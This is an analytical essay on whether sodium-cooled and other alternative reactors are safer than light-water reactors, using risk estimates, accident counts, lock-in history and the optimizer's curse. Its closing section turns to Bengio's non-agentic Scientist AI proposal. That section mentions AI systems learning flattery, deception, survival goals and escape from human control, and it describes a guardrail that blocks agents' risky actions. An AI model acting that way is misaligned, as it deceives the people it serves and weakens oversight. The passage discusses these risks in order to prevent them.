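Nobody has a credible estimate of the weapons risk of a reactor type, but there are many figures for accidents. Engineers have calculated the chance of core damage since the 1960s, and power reactors have now run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, during which some cores have melted. The calculated risk is lower for SFRs than for older LWRs, while a simple count of accidents favours LWRs. Neither result is reliable enough to rank the types.

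### Calculated core damage

Tzanos, Hanan and Adamantiades (1983) compared a typical large SFR design with pressurized water reactors. They estimated the core damage frequency at about 1 in 1,000,000 per year for the SFR and about 6 in 100,000 for the water reactors, or 60 times as high. They attributed the SFR's lower frequency to its two different shutdown systems, its passive removal of decay heat, and its low sensitivity to broken pipes.

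The study covered only accidents that begin inside the plant, so it left out earthquakes and floods. For the SFR, Tzanos and colleagues analysed two starting faults in depth, loss of outside power and loss of feedwater. They used existing studies for the water reactors.

PRISM, the GE design whose passive cooling Argonne later examined, has a lower figure still. Alrammah (2022), in *Application of probabilistic safety assessment (PSA)*, gives 8.5 in 100,000,000 per year for one reactor module, or one damaged core in about 12 million years. The calculation starts from 21 possible events and adds up their contributions:

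$$\text{Core damage frequency} = \sum_{i=1}^{21} f_i\,p_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how often event $i$ happens and $p_i$ is the chance that it goes on to damage the core. Half of PRISM's total comes from the loss of one main pump. In the study, this event has an estimated frequency of 0.16 per year and contributes 4.24 × 10⁻⁸ per year to the total, so the chance that everything meant to protect the core then fails must be about 1 in 3.8 million. No test could measure a probability that small. Analysts calculate it by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate systems. The same method gives one of PRISM's accident types a frequency of about 2 × 10⁻³³ per year, or once in 5 × 10³² years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

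Alrammah took these numbers mainly from GE's own 1987 safety study and warns that their absolute values are very uncertain. He also cites 3 in 1,000,000 for a related American design and 22 in 1,000,000 for EBR-II, the only one of the three that was built. EBR-II's figure is about 260 times PRISM's but only about a third of the one Tzanos and colleagues gave for water reactors.

### What the studies left out

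*A Review of U.S. Sodium Fast Reactor PRA Experience* (Grabaskas, 2014) examines four American risk studies, including the 1987 PRISM study and the EBR-II study.

| Study | Human error | Computer simulation of the accidents | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River breeder (1984) | Detailed analysis | None | No detailed analysis |
| SAFR, a modular SFR (1985) | No analysis | None | Same factor of 10 for every input |
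| PRISM (1987) | Very limited | Little or none | None, best estimates only |
| EBR-II (1991) | Detailed analysis | Yes | Detailed, except for natural circulation |

PRISM's analysts modelled how equipment could fail for only three of its systems. These models were fairly simple, left out supporting systems and human error, and relied on judgement for much of their data. The NRC thought the analysts had understated many of the failure probabilities. It also criticized them for estimating releases from PRISM's metal fuel by scaling the results of experiments on oxide fuel.

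Even the EBR-II study assumed that sodium would circulate naturally inside the vessel. Tests had shown that it did so in an intact reactor, but the study did not account for the chance that circulation might fail. The final version also omitted earthquakes. The other three projects would probably have had more thorough risk studies if the US government had not cancelled them before their designs were finished.

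Risk estimates for sodium fast reactors (SFRs) have been slow to arrive. In *Toward a Generic PRA Framework for Sodium Fast Reactors*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe how to build a general risk model for pool-type SFRs, but calculating frequencies with it is the next step. They want analysts to work out when passive cooling and expansion will succeed, rather than assume that they will. They also consider core damage frequency insufficient by itself, because it does not measure how much radioactivity escapes. Little is public about how Natrium's developers have modelled its accidents, so outsiders have no good way to check a risk figure for it.

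LWR studies have similar problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) compared the studies for two plants of the same standardized design, Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri. Some events were reportedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) lists results from major American and German studies that range from 4 to 340 in 1,000,000 per year. The highest is 85 times the lowest, a wider gap than the one Tzanos and colleagues found between sodium and water.

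Some risk estimates are very low partly because they assume that failures are independent. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that in 1966 General Electric calculated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe by assuming that each of three major systems fails once in 100 years and multiplying the three chances together. Raju then applies the same reasoning to Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years.

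### Light-water reactors with passive cooling

The older water reactors in the 1983 comparison are no longer the best LWRs available. Westinghouse's AP1000, a pressurized water reactor of about 1,100 MW, also removes decay heat without pumps. Once the pressure has dropped, water from a large tank inside the containment can flow into the reactor by gravity. Steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment shell, while water from a roof tank runs down the outside and rising air carries the heat away. The roof tank holds enough water for three days, after which someone has to refill it. Valves must open to start these cooling systems, so the AP1000 still relies on some moving parts.

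Westinghouse calculates a core damage frequency of 5.09 in 10,000,000 per year for the AP1000, about half the 1983 figure for the SFR. PRISM's figure is lower, but it applies to one small module. Six of the 1987 modules would have produced about as much electricity as one AP1000, and their frequencies add up to 5.1 in 10,000,000 per year. The two designs therefore have about the same calculated frequency for the same output, although an accident in one module would involve a smaller core. Alrammah cautions that several reactors on one site can create risks beyond the sum of their individual risks.

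The AP1000's figure has the same weaknesses as PRISM's, and the first six AP1000s have run for only about 40 reactor-years. But the comparison shows that LWRs can also have the advantage of passive cooling. Lyman argues that LWRs could adopt nearly all the innovations that developers of other types advertise.

### How many cores have melted?

After Fukushima, the physicist Thomas Cochran compiled a list of reactors whose cores had been damaged. He testified at a U.S. Senate hearing in April 2011 that cores had melted far more often than the NRC considers safe (*Review of the Nuclear Emergency in Japan*, 2015). A newspaper article reproduced in Fuller's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns* (2011) gives his result as one accident per 1,309 reactor-years, based on about 14,400 reactor-years. That makes 11 accidents, though The New York Times' *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns via NY Times*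 (2011) gives the number as a dozen. The rate is almost eight times the American goal of no more than one accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

Other counts differ greatly. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* counts only two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, while Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten cases of core damage.

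| Count | What it includes | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | "Major" accidents | 2 | Over 20,000 | 10,000 years |
| Rose and Sweeting | Melts in power reactors, Fukushima once | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 years |
| Raju | Melts in commercial reactors, each core separately | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 years |
| Visualizing Energy | Core damage, Fukushima once | 10 | Over 19,000 | 1,900 years |
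| Cochran | Core damage, including test reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1,309 years |

All five counts combine different types of reactor. The newspaper article's examples from Cochran's list include accidents at two sodium-cooled reactors (the Sodium Reactor Experiment and Fermi 1), one LWR (Three Mile Island) and Chernobyl. Rose and Sweeting's four accidents are two at LWR plants (Three Mile Island and Fukushima), Chernobyl, and a 1967 accident at Chapelcross, a British gas-cooled plant.

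Five of Raju's eight cores were in LWRs: three at Fukushima, one at Three Mile Island and one at Greifswald in East Germany, where he records a partial meltdown in 1989. Of the other three, two were in gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in France and one was at Chernobyl. Neither list includes any sodium-cooled reactor, because both exclude Fermi 1 as experimental.

### Accident rates for sodium and water

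Three sodium-cooled or similar reactors melted fuel: EBR-I, the Sodium Reactor Experiment and Fermi 1. To turn this into a rate, the operating years must cover the same kinds of plant as the accidents. The SFRs that Cochran and colleagues list had operating periods of about 370 years by 2010. The Sodium Reactor Experiment had a graphite moderator, so it does not belong with them. Adding its operating years and those of its successor at Hallam, Nebraska, brings the total to about 380, and the rate is

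$$\frac{3}{380} \approx 0.8\ \text{percent per year}$$

Three accidents are few enough for luck to matter a lot. Rose and Sweeting allow for luck with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing $x$ accidents when the expected number is $\lambda$:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x}{x!}$$

With an expected number of 0.62 accidents, three or more would happen 2.5 percent of the time, and with 8.77, three or fewer would happen equally often. Dividing these expected numbers by 380 years gives a 95 percent range of about 0.16 to 2.3 percent per year. Excluding the Sodium Reactor Experiment's accident and years leaves two melts in 370 years, or 0.5 percent per year, with a range of 0.07 to 2.0 percent.

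None of these sources gives operating years for LWRs alone. LWRs made up 83 percent of power reactors in 2022 and a smaller share in earlier decades, so a reasonable estimate is three quarters of Raju's total, or about 11,400 reactor-years. Five cores melted in that time, which is a rate of 0.04 percent per reactor per year, with a range of 0.014 to 0.10 percent. This method assumes that the accidents were independent, but one tsunami caused three of the five. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers the rate to 0.03 percent, with a range of 0.005 to 0.08 percent.

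On these figures, sodium-cooled reactors melted fuel 10 to 30 times as often as LWRs, but only the sodium figure includes test reactors. Early LWRs had serious accidents too. In January 1961, three operators at SL-1, a small US Army boiling water reactor in Idaho, died after someone pulled a control rod out too far by hand and the power surged. A fair LWR count that included test reactors would add SL-1 and the operating years of every small water-cooled reactor, but there is no good total for those years.

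The alternative is to leave test reactors out on both sides. BN-350, Phénix, PFR, BN-600, Superphénix and Russia's newer BN-800 have run for a total of about 150 reactor-years without a core melting. Whether to add Fermi 1 is debatable, because Rose and Sweeting call it experimental, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Brief History of Nuclear Accidents Worldwide* describes it as the only liquid-metal breeder to have operated commercially in the United States. Including it would raise the number of core melts in sodium-cooled power plants from zero to one.

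### What an accident-free record can show

A record with no accidents still allows for quite a high rate. If the true rate is $\lambda$ per year, the chance of no accidents in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. That chance falls to 5 percent when

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

By the statistical rule of three, 300 accident-free reactor-years exclude only accident rates above about 1 percent per year, which is more than 20 times the estimate for LWRs. SFRs have operated for more than 300 reactor-years since the Fermi 1 accident with no recorded core melt, so their record since then supports roughly this limit. Even this limit favors SFRs, because starting the count just after the last accident makes any technology look safer.

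The larger sodium plants' 150 years of operation without a melt rule out only melt rates above 2 percent a year. If those plants were as prone to melting as LWRs have been, the expected number of melts in 150 years would be 0.07, and the chance of having none would be about 94 percent. Having no melts would also be likely if the plants were several times safer or several times more dangerous than LWRs.

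The other alternatives provide even less evidence. HTGRs have accumulated about 100 reactor-years, counting long periods when some stood idle. None has had a core melt, which excludes rates above about 3 percent per reactor-year. But melting is the wrong test for HTGRs, because the AVR badly contaminated its cooling circuit without melting anything. MSRs have fewer than ten reactor-years, enough to exclude only rates above about 40 percent, and since their fuel is already liquid, it isn't clear what would count as a core melt.

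Operators would need about 35 million accident-free reactor-years to confirm PRISM's calculated frequency in this way. A fleet of 441 power reactors, the world's total in 2022, would take about 80,000 years to accumulate them.

### Should the early accidents count?

Supporters of SFRs can fairly object that all three fuel melts in sodium-cooled reactors happened between 1955 and 1966, in small reactors built partly to teach engineers how such reactors behave. EBR-I melted during a deliberate test. Later designers changed the shape of the coolant inlets to prevent a repeat of the Fermi 1 accident. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes engineers responding similarly to accidents in other countries, by saying that they do not build or operate their own reactors that way.

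The reply is often true, but a fix removes only one cause of accidents. Engineers also corrected the instruments and training that failed at Three Mile Island, so a count that leaves out Fermi 1 because its fault was fixed should leave out Three Mile Island too. A new SFR would also be an early plant of its type. Natrium differs from every reactor in the sodium record in size, fuel enrichment or heat exchangers, and its operators will have to learn how it behaves.

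Supporters can also object that a melted core is a poor measure of harm. LWRs have a far worse record of harming the public than SFRs, mainly because of Fukushima.

LWRs have also operated for about 30 times as many reactor-years as SFRs. If SFRs were as likely as LWRs, per year of operation, to cause a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, we would expect only 0.03 such disasters in their 370 reactor-years. The lack of one is therefore weak evidence that large SFRs could not cause one. The early reactors' small cores also contained much less radioactive material than a commercial core would, so the mild consequences of their accidents are a poor guide to those of a full-scale core-disruptive accident.

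*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) finds that nuclear accidents have become rarer but more severe. It estimates a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, with 388 reactors in operation. A reactor type that often damages a little fuel but almost never releases it could be safer than one with fewer but larger accidents. The record for the alternatives is too short to show whether any of them fits this pattern.

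### Do Chernobyl and Windscale belong in the comparison?

The Chernobyl and Windscale reactors both used graphite as moderator, so neither accident was an LWR accident. The Windscale reactor, which caught fire in England in 1957, was cooled by air and made plutonium for weapons. Counting either accident against the LWR would make the alternatives look better than they should. This happens whenever someone compares a new design with an accident rate pooled across reactor types.

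Counting Chernobyl and Windscale against the alternatives would be just as misleading. No one proposes to cool graphite with air again, and helium does not react with graphite. But two of the physical effects are still relevant. A large sodium-cooled fast reactor can have a positive void coefficient, as Chernobyl did, although metal fuel and thermal expansion may outweigh it. The Windscale fire shows the danger of letting air reach a hot graphite core. The World Nuclear Association also stresses that Chernobyl's fire burned with no provision for containment, which is relevant when designers ask to omit the conventional containment building.

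### How much have light-water reactors improved?

The LWR record goes back to the 1950s, so an LWR running today may be less risky than the record indicates. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) blamed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl on poor operator training and flawed designs, both of which the industry has since improved. It cited the IAEA's safety advisers, who believed best practice would make major releases from existing plants about 15 times rarer.

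The measured improvement is smaller. Rose and Sweeting analysed 99 incidents and accidents of all sizes and found that the rate fell from 1 percent per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.4 percent in 2010. A shorter list of 16 more serious events showed no clear trend. Reporting also distorts such counts. The United States recorded 54 events, but would have had about 15 at the rate of other countries. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants were worse or more of their events were recorded.

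The decade after Fukushima does not settle whether LWRs became safer. They ran for roughly 3,500 reactor-years in that time without a core melting. At the earlier rate of three core-melt events in 11,400 reactor-years, about one would have been expected, so there was a 40 percent chance of seeing none even if safety had not improved.

The historical record is a better test of the old calculations. In 1975, a study for the NRC put the chance of a core melt in American LWRs at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The actual rate for LWRs has been about five times that if Fukushima counts as one accident, or nine times if each melted core counts separately. With Fukushima counted once, the low end of the 95 percent range for the actual rate is just above the study's figure, so bad luck could explain much of the difference.

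Raju goes further and argues that the record refutes the much lower figures for new designs. At a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 per year, 15,247 reactor-years would be expected to produce 0.0015 melted cores, yet there were eight. But those figures describe newer reactors than the ones that melted, so the comparison isn't decisive. Raju answers that his conclusion holds even if safety has improved exponentially over time, but this assumes steady improvement, and a design like the AP1000 is meant to be a sudden step. His doubts about the method are harder to dismiss. If analysts underestimated the risk of a familiar reactor by a factor of five, they could easily be further off with an SFR that nobody has run.

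### The 2021 ratings and a rebuttal

In 2021 Lyman rated SFRs and MSRs worse than LWRs on safety and recorded "not enough information" for HTGRs. He relied mainly on qualitative judgement because risk studies as rigorous as those for LWRs did not exist for the other types.

Lyman was uncertain about HTGRs because the evidence was mixed. TRISO fuel holds its fission products at temperatures that would destroy LWR fuel, but manufacturers had not shown they could make it consistently well. Researchers in Idaho had also ended a test of the fuel early after it began to release too much radioactivity. Lyman thought that leaving out a leak-tight containment might also cancel any advantage of the fuel.

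Lyman rates MSRs but not HTGRs, even though MSRs have run for far less time. He bases his judgement of MSRs on how they work, particularly the radioactive gas that leaves the fuel every day and how quickly the salt can overheat. Those are good reasons to expect trouble, but they do not establish how often it would lead to a large release. The hazards he lists for SFRs are real, but the accident record does not show that a modern SFR would harm more people than an LWR.

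In a self-published review, *Advanced isn't always better, but that's no reason to burn down*, Smithpeters (2022) objects to rating the new types at all. He argues that engineers know how LWRs perform but have no comparable data for reactors that have not completed a commercial demonstration. In his view, an unfavourable rating shows only that development is unfinished, and engineers normally find and remove hazards as they build and test.

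He is right that data are missing, but their absence also undermines any claim that the new reactors are safer. Some of his assurances also conflict with the record. He writes that SFRs have operated for decades without difficulty from sodium reactions, but Monju had a sodium fire and tubes burst at PFR.

Lyman wanted the NRC to decide whether new designs need prototypes before full-scale plants go ahead. Smithpeters replies that a commercial-scale reactor can supply any data that a prototype could. That may be true, but without a prototype, any serious mistake in Natrium's design could first show up in an 840 MW core with no conventional containment.

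## Are neglected safer designs usually overrated in hindsight?

The operating record is too short to show whether SFRs, HTGRs or MSRs are safer than LWRs, so many people argue from history instead. They have good evidence that the LWR won because the US Navy developed it first, but this does not show, as they infer, that the industry left a safer design behind. A design that hardly anyone has built also tends to look better than it would have proved in use.

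### What the lock-in argument proves

The economist Robin Cowan made the best-known version of the argument in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). The argument applies to technologies with increasing returns, which get better or cheaper as more people adopt them. Engineers who build a reactor learn things that mostly help with the next reactor of the same type.

Suppose buyers compare two designs, A and B, whose merits before anyone has built them are $a$ and $b$. Each plant adds an amount $r$ to the merit of its own type. After $n_A$ and $n_B$ plants, a buyer prefers A if

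$$r\,(n_A - n_B) > b - a$$

If design A has a big enough head start, it wins even if design B was better to begin with, and each new order makes A's lead harder to overcome.

Zirconium, the metal used in LWR cladding, shows how large such a head start could be. Bovey reports in *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959* that American producers made about 86 pounds of it in 1948 and charged $135 to $235 a pound. In 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission contracted for 2.2 million pounds a year, more than 25,000 times as much, at $4.80 to $8 a pound, less than 4 percent of the 1948 price. Companies that built LWRs could use this supply, but it was little help to anyone building an SFR or an MSR.

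Even Rickover did not think water was the obvious choice for power stations. In April 1957, eight months before Shippingport began supplying electricity, a congressman asked him which type of civil reactor he would choose, and he replied, "Gas cooled." Nuclear Engineering International cites Cowan for the similarly limited conclusion that LWRs were not an obvious choice over gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors and that mostly non-technical factors decided the matter.

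Cowan's argument therefore shows that the winning design need not be the best, but it does not show that any losing design was better, because a design with the same head start would also have won if it had been the best. Cowan notes that light water has a reputation for being inferior, but a technology can be inferior in cost or efficiency without being less safe.

Other writers go further. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post that refers readers to Cowan, says LWRs "blocked other solutions that were both safer and more economical". *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* says path dependence, the lasting influence of early choices, kept engineers from developing a safer reactor. Both assume that a safer reactor was available, which cannot be established from the lock-in argument.

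### The keyboard that was supposed to be better

Economists' favourite example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, also lacks good evidence that the neglected design was better. August Dvorak patented a layout in 1936 that was meant to be faster, and in 1985 the economic historian Paul David presented QWERTY as a case of an industry stuck with the wrong standard. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

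*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) retells the story of the Dvorak keyboard, which got much of its reputation from a US Navy experiment in 1944. Fourteen typists practised on the keyboard for 83 hours, and their average speed rose 75 percent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained only 28 percent.

The experimenters had compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but for the QWERTY typists they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid part of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the measured gain almost in half. They also found a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

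In the 1950s Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak keyboard. With further practice they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. Strong's sample was small, and Liebowitz and Margolis's account is not neutral either, because they were arguing against government intervention in markets.

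Dvorak's layout may still be slightly better. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards, and they were 4 percent faster on Dvorak's. But his layout would have caused more jams on early typewriters. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, explain that neighbouring typebars, the metal strips that print the letters, tended to jam. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, Dvorak's layout puts consecutive letters on neighbouring bars 2,358 times, compared with 146 for QWERTY.

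The Dvorak keyboard had at most a small advantage over QWERTY, and much of the evidence for a large one came from its inventor. The very low risk estimate for the PRISM reactor also came from the company that designed it.

### Paper reactors and real ones

Rickover had warned about untested designs in a memo of 5 June 1953, reproduced as *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo*. It describes "academic" reactors as simple, small, cheap and quick to build, but not under construction, whereas "practical" reactors are under construction, behind schedule, expensive and complicated, and need an immense amount of work on apparently trivial items. According to the Brazilian naval journal RMB, Rickover later read the memo to Congress, and the phrase "paper reactors" became popular only afterwards.

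His explanation was that someone designing a reactor on paper can erase a mistake that someone building a plant would have to live with in public. People with paper designs also have more time to talk about them, and more confidence because they have not yet faced the practical difficulties, so policymakers hear more from them.

The 16 characteristics in Rickover's lists concern cost, size, time and complexity, not safety. But his warning applies to safety too, because many of the accidents at the alternative reactors began with apparently trivial parts. A badly shaped sensor sheath caused Monju's sodium fire, and loose screws later caused its refuelling machine to fall. Oil from a pump blocked the MSRE's gas system. Drawings of these reactors would have shown the low pressure or passive cooling, but not these faults.

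The academic reactor Rickover used as an example was itself water-cooled, so he was not simply defending water against its rivals. He also rejected sodium partly on experience. His programme built a sodium-cooled reactor for the submarine *Seawolf*, which went to sea in 1957, and replaced it with a water-cooled one in 1959 after repeated maintenance problems.

### Hazards that only operation reveals

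Engineers have had far more opportunity to discover faults in LWRs than in the alternatives. Suppose a reactor type has an unknown fault that causes trouble on average once in 1,000 reactor-years. The formula used earlier for accident-free records also gives the chance that the fault has already appeared. In the LWRs' roughly 11,400 reactor-years, it would have appeared about 11 times and would almost certainly be well known. In the SFRs' 370 reactor-years, the chance that it has appeared at least once is 31 percent, or 10 percent if Sauvage's count of only 105 reactor-years is used. The chance is also about 10 percent for HTGRs, with about 100 reactor-years, and less than 1 percent for MSRs.

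The alternatives produced several surprises even in their short histories. The AVR's operators did not know how hot its core was until they sent in the monitor pebbles, and Oak Ridge discovered in 1994 that uranium had been escaping from the fuel that was drained from the MSRE in 1969. These few reactors probably did not reveal every serious problem.

Arguments made after an accident often ignore this difference. Fukushima raises the question of whether an SFR would have survived the loss of power, but a fair comparison would also include the sodium fires, blocked assemblies and refuelling accidents that a large fleet of SFRs would have had over the same decades.

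Operating a reactor design also lets engineers find and correct its faults, as they did after Three Mile Island, so some of the accidents in the LWR's long record led to repairs. A neglected design's faults stay hidden and uncorrected, so its reputation stays clean.

### The optimizer's curse

A design can be overrated even when nobody is biased and every design gets the same scrutiny. Someone who compares several uncertain estimates and picks the best tends to pick one that happens to be too favourable. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse.

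Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their calculations. If four options are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error, the most favourable estimate will overstate its option's value by an average of 1.03 standard deviations.

Now apply this to four equally safe reactor designs, with risk estimates that are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of ten is one unit, so take that as the standard deviation. The best-looking design then appears safer than it is by a typical factor of

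$$10^{1.03} \approx 11$$

The median exaggeration is almost exactly a factor of ten. The best-looking design will seem safer than it is unless all four estimates are too pessimistic, so the chance of overrating it is 15 in 16.

The effect grows with the number of designs:

| Equally safe designs compared | Average error of the best estimate, in standard deviations | Typical exaggeration of safety |
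|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 times |
| 4 | 1.03 | 11 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 times |

Unequal knowledge makes this worse for the new designs. Suppose engineers know the LWR's risk exactly but have only rough, independent estimates for three alternatives, all of which are in fact as safe as the LWR. Each alternative has an even chance of looking safer than the LWR, so at least one will look safer seven times out of eight. An advocate who picks that one will wrongly conclude that it is safer, even if the estimate was made honestly.

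The exaggeration is greatest when the designs are equally safe. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives revised results for three options that differ. If each reactor were ten times safer than the next and estimates were typically wrong by a factor of ten, the average exaggeration would be about 3.5 times. The original paper had put it at the equivalent of 1.7 times because of a programming error. The design with the best estimate would be the safest 73 percent of the time. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, points out that choosing the best-looking option is not a bad decision, but believing its estimate is a mistake.

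Shared errors reduce the effect. If every risk study leaves out earthquakes, all the designs will look too safe, but none will stand out because of it. Risk studies of different reactors share methods and omissions, so a factor of 11 is an illustration and should not be used to correct any particular figure.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. With normally distributed errors and an initial expectation that a new design is about as safe as an LWR, the formula is

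$$\text{best guess} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{estimate}$$

The estimate and best guess are base-10 logarithms of how many times safer the design is than an LWR. $\tau$ is how much designs truly differ, typically, and $\sigma$ is the typical error in an estimate. If designs differ by a factor of about three ($\tau = 0.5$) and estimates are wrong by a factor of ten ($\sigma = 1$), the estimate gets a weight of only 0.2. A design that looks 100 times safer is then probably about 2.5 times safer.

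The correction can also reverse a ranking. A design that looks only five times safer, on evidence accurate to within a factor of two, would be corrected to about 3.3 times safer and overtake the design with the larger claim. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the initial expectation, and no data fix the value of $\tau$ for reactors. But taking a large estimate at face value also assumes that $\tau$ is much bigger than the error.

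The winner's curse also occurs outside engineering. Using refugee matching as an example, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that the curse causes a popular method for estimating the benefits of decision rules to exaggerate them.

### Experience with other technologies

If these arguments are right, neglected designs will often disappoint, but nobody seems to have counted how often they do. The closest thing to a count comes from laboratory markets run by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, whom Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes. In 60 rounds of competition between a better and a worse platform, their subjects never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a substantial head start. Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), summarized this as the market always choosing the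 superior platform.

That summary was too strong. Heggedal and Helland (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, repeated the experiment and got the same result, but it disappeared when they raised some payoffs that players should not normally receive. In any case, the experimenters had decided in advance which platform was better, while reactor buyers did not know for certain which design was safer.

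Individual cases point both ways. Early refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. Around 1930, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace them. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, but decades later scientists discovered that they damage the ozone layer. More recently, many manufacturers replaced bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient suspected of disrupting hormones, with the closely related bisphenol S. Laboratory studies then found that bisphenol S has similar hormonal effects.

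Like liquid sodium, CFCs removed one hazard and introduced another. Reactor designers knew from the start that sodium burns, but nobody in 1930 was looking for damage to the ozone layer.

Some safer designs did deserve more support than they got. George Westinghouse's automatic air brake of the 1870s applied itself if a train broke apart and lost air pressure, much as a passive reactor system acts without power. American railways were slow to buy it for freight trains, whose crews kept climbing along the roofs to turn brake wheels by hand. Congress required power brakes and automatic couplers in 1893, and the crews' work became much safer.

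American carmakers likewise fought a federal airbag requirement for more than a decade. Airbags have since saved tens of thousands of lives in the United States, so their supporters were right. But early airbags inflated hard enough to kill some children and small adults, a danger that became clear only once millions of cars had them.

Nobody can estimate from such cases how often neglected safer designs are overrated. People remember the substitutes that backfired and the life-saving inventions that industry resisted, but forget the many replacements that turned out slightly better or worse. Designs that nobody adopts also produce no results to count. The air brake and the airbag could be vindicated only because governments eventually required them.

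### When a new design gets too little credit

The optimizer's curse also works in reverse. The worst-looking of four equally safe designs will typically appear about ten times more dangerous than it is. Whether a neglected reactor is overrated therefore depends partly on who chose it for discussion. Supporters tend to choose the design with the best estimates, while an established company trying to dismiss its rivals would choose the one with the worst.

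Regulators can underrate a new design because they have too little data. By the rule of three, operators would need about 7,500 reactor-years without a core melt to show that a new type melts less often than the estimated LWR rate of 0.04 percent a year. That would take ten reactors 750 years. If regulators insisted on such evidence, they could never approve a new design, however safe.

Regulators can demand the extra protection that Lyman discusses, which is reasonable when a mistake would harm people living nearby. But this protection also raises costs, so fewer plants get built and operating data stay scarce. The light-water reactor largely escaped this problem because the Navy paid for its early development.

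Early trouble can also give a reactor type a worse reputation than it deserves. Rickover condemned sodium-cooled reactors in 1956, after experience with only the first few plants, but BN-600 later ran productively for years despite its leaks. Someone who judged the type only by *Seawolf* would not have seen how much operators could improve.

Rickover's example of an academic reactor turned out better than he expected. Its fuel was supposed to produce at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat per ton in water at 600°F (about 316°C). In 1953, no fuel of that kind had produced more than 4,000, and eight years of work had not yielded cladding that lasted well even in water at 200°F. Water-cooled reactors now get more than 60,000 megawatt-days per ton.

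## What does the reactor record suggest about non-agentic AI?

AI researchers are also debating a safer design that industry has passed over. The leading AI companies are building agents, systems that plan and act on their own to reach goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants developers to build non-agentic AI instead, which would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. The case for it resembles the case for an inherently safe reactor, because in both cases the designers hope to leave out the source of danger.

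### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI. The paper argues that an AI needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals to escape human control, and that removing any one of these would prevent most such accidents. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could affect the world only through the probabilities it gives as answers.

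In their view, today's systems can pick up unwanted goals in two ways. The systems learn to imitate human writing, and humans want things such as their own survival. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which can also reward flattery and deception.

Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the data and give more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. An inference machine would then answer questions by averaging over the theories:

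$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, \theta)$$

Here $X$ is the question, $Y$ a possible answer, $D$ the data and $\theta$ a theory. Suppose two theories fit the evidence on a drug equally well, but the chance of liver damage is 1 percent under one and 41 percent under the other. The average is 21 percent. A system that used only the first theory would report 1 percent and miss the danger. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum.

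Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system to form hypotheses and choose experiments. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Later, it could help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. In the near term, they would adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, but they would train the full version from scratch because existing models already imitate people.

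### Older arguments about tools and predictors

Researchers were already arguing about whether an AI without goals could be useful and stay safe. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs, which only compute answers for people to act on, will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents, which can act on their own and learn how to learn. If Branwen is right, a company that builds only tool AIs will lose business to one that builds agents.

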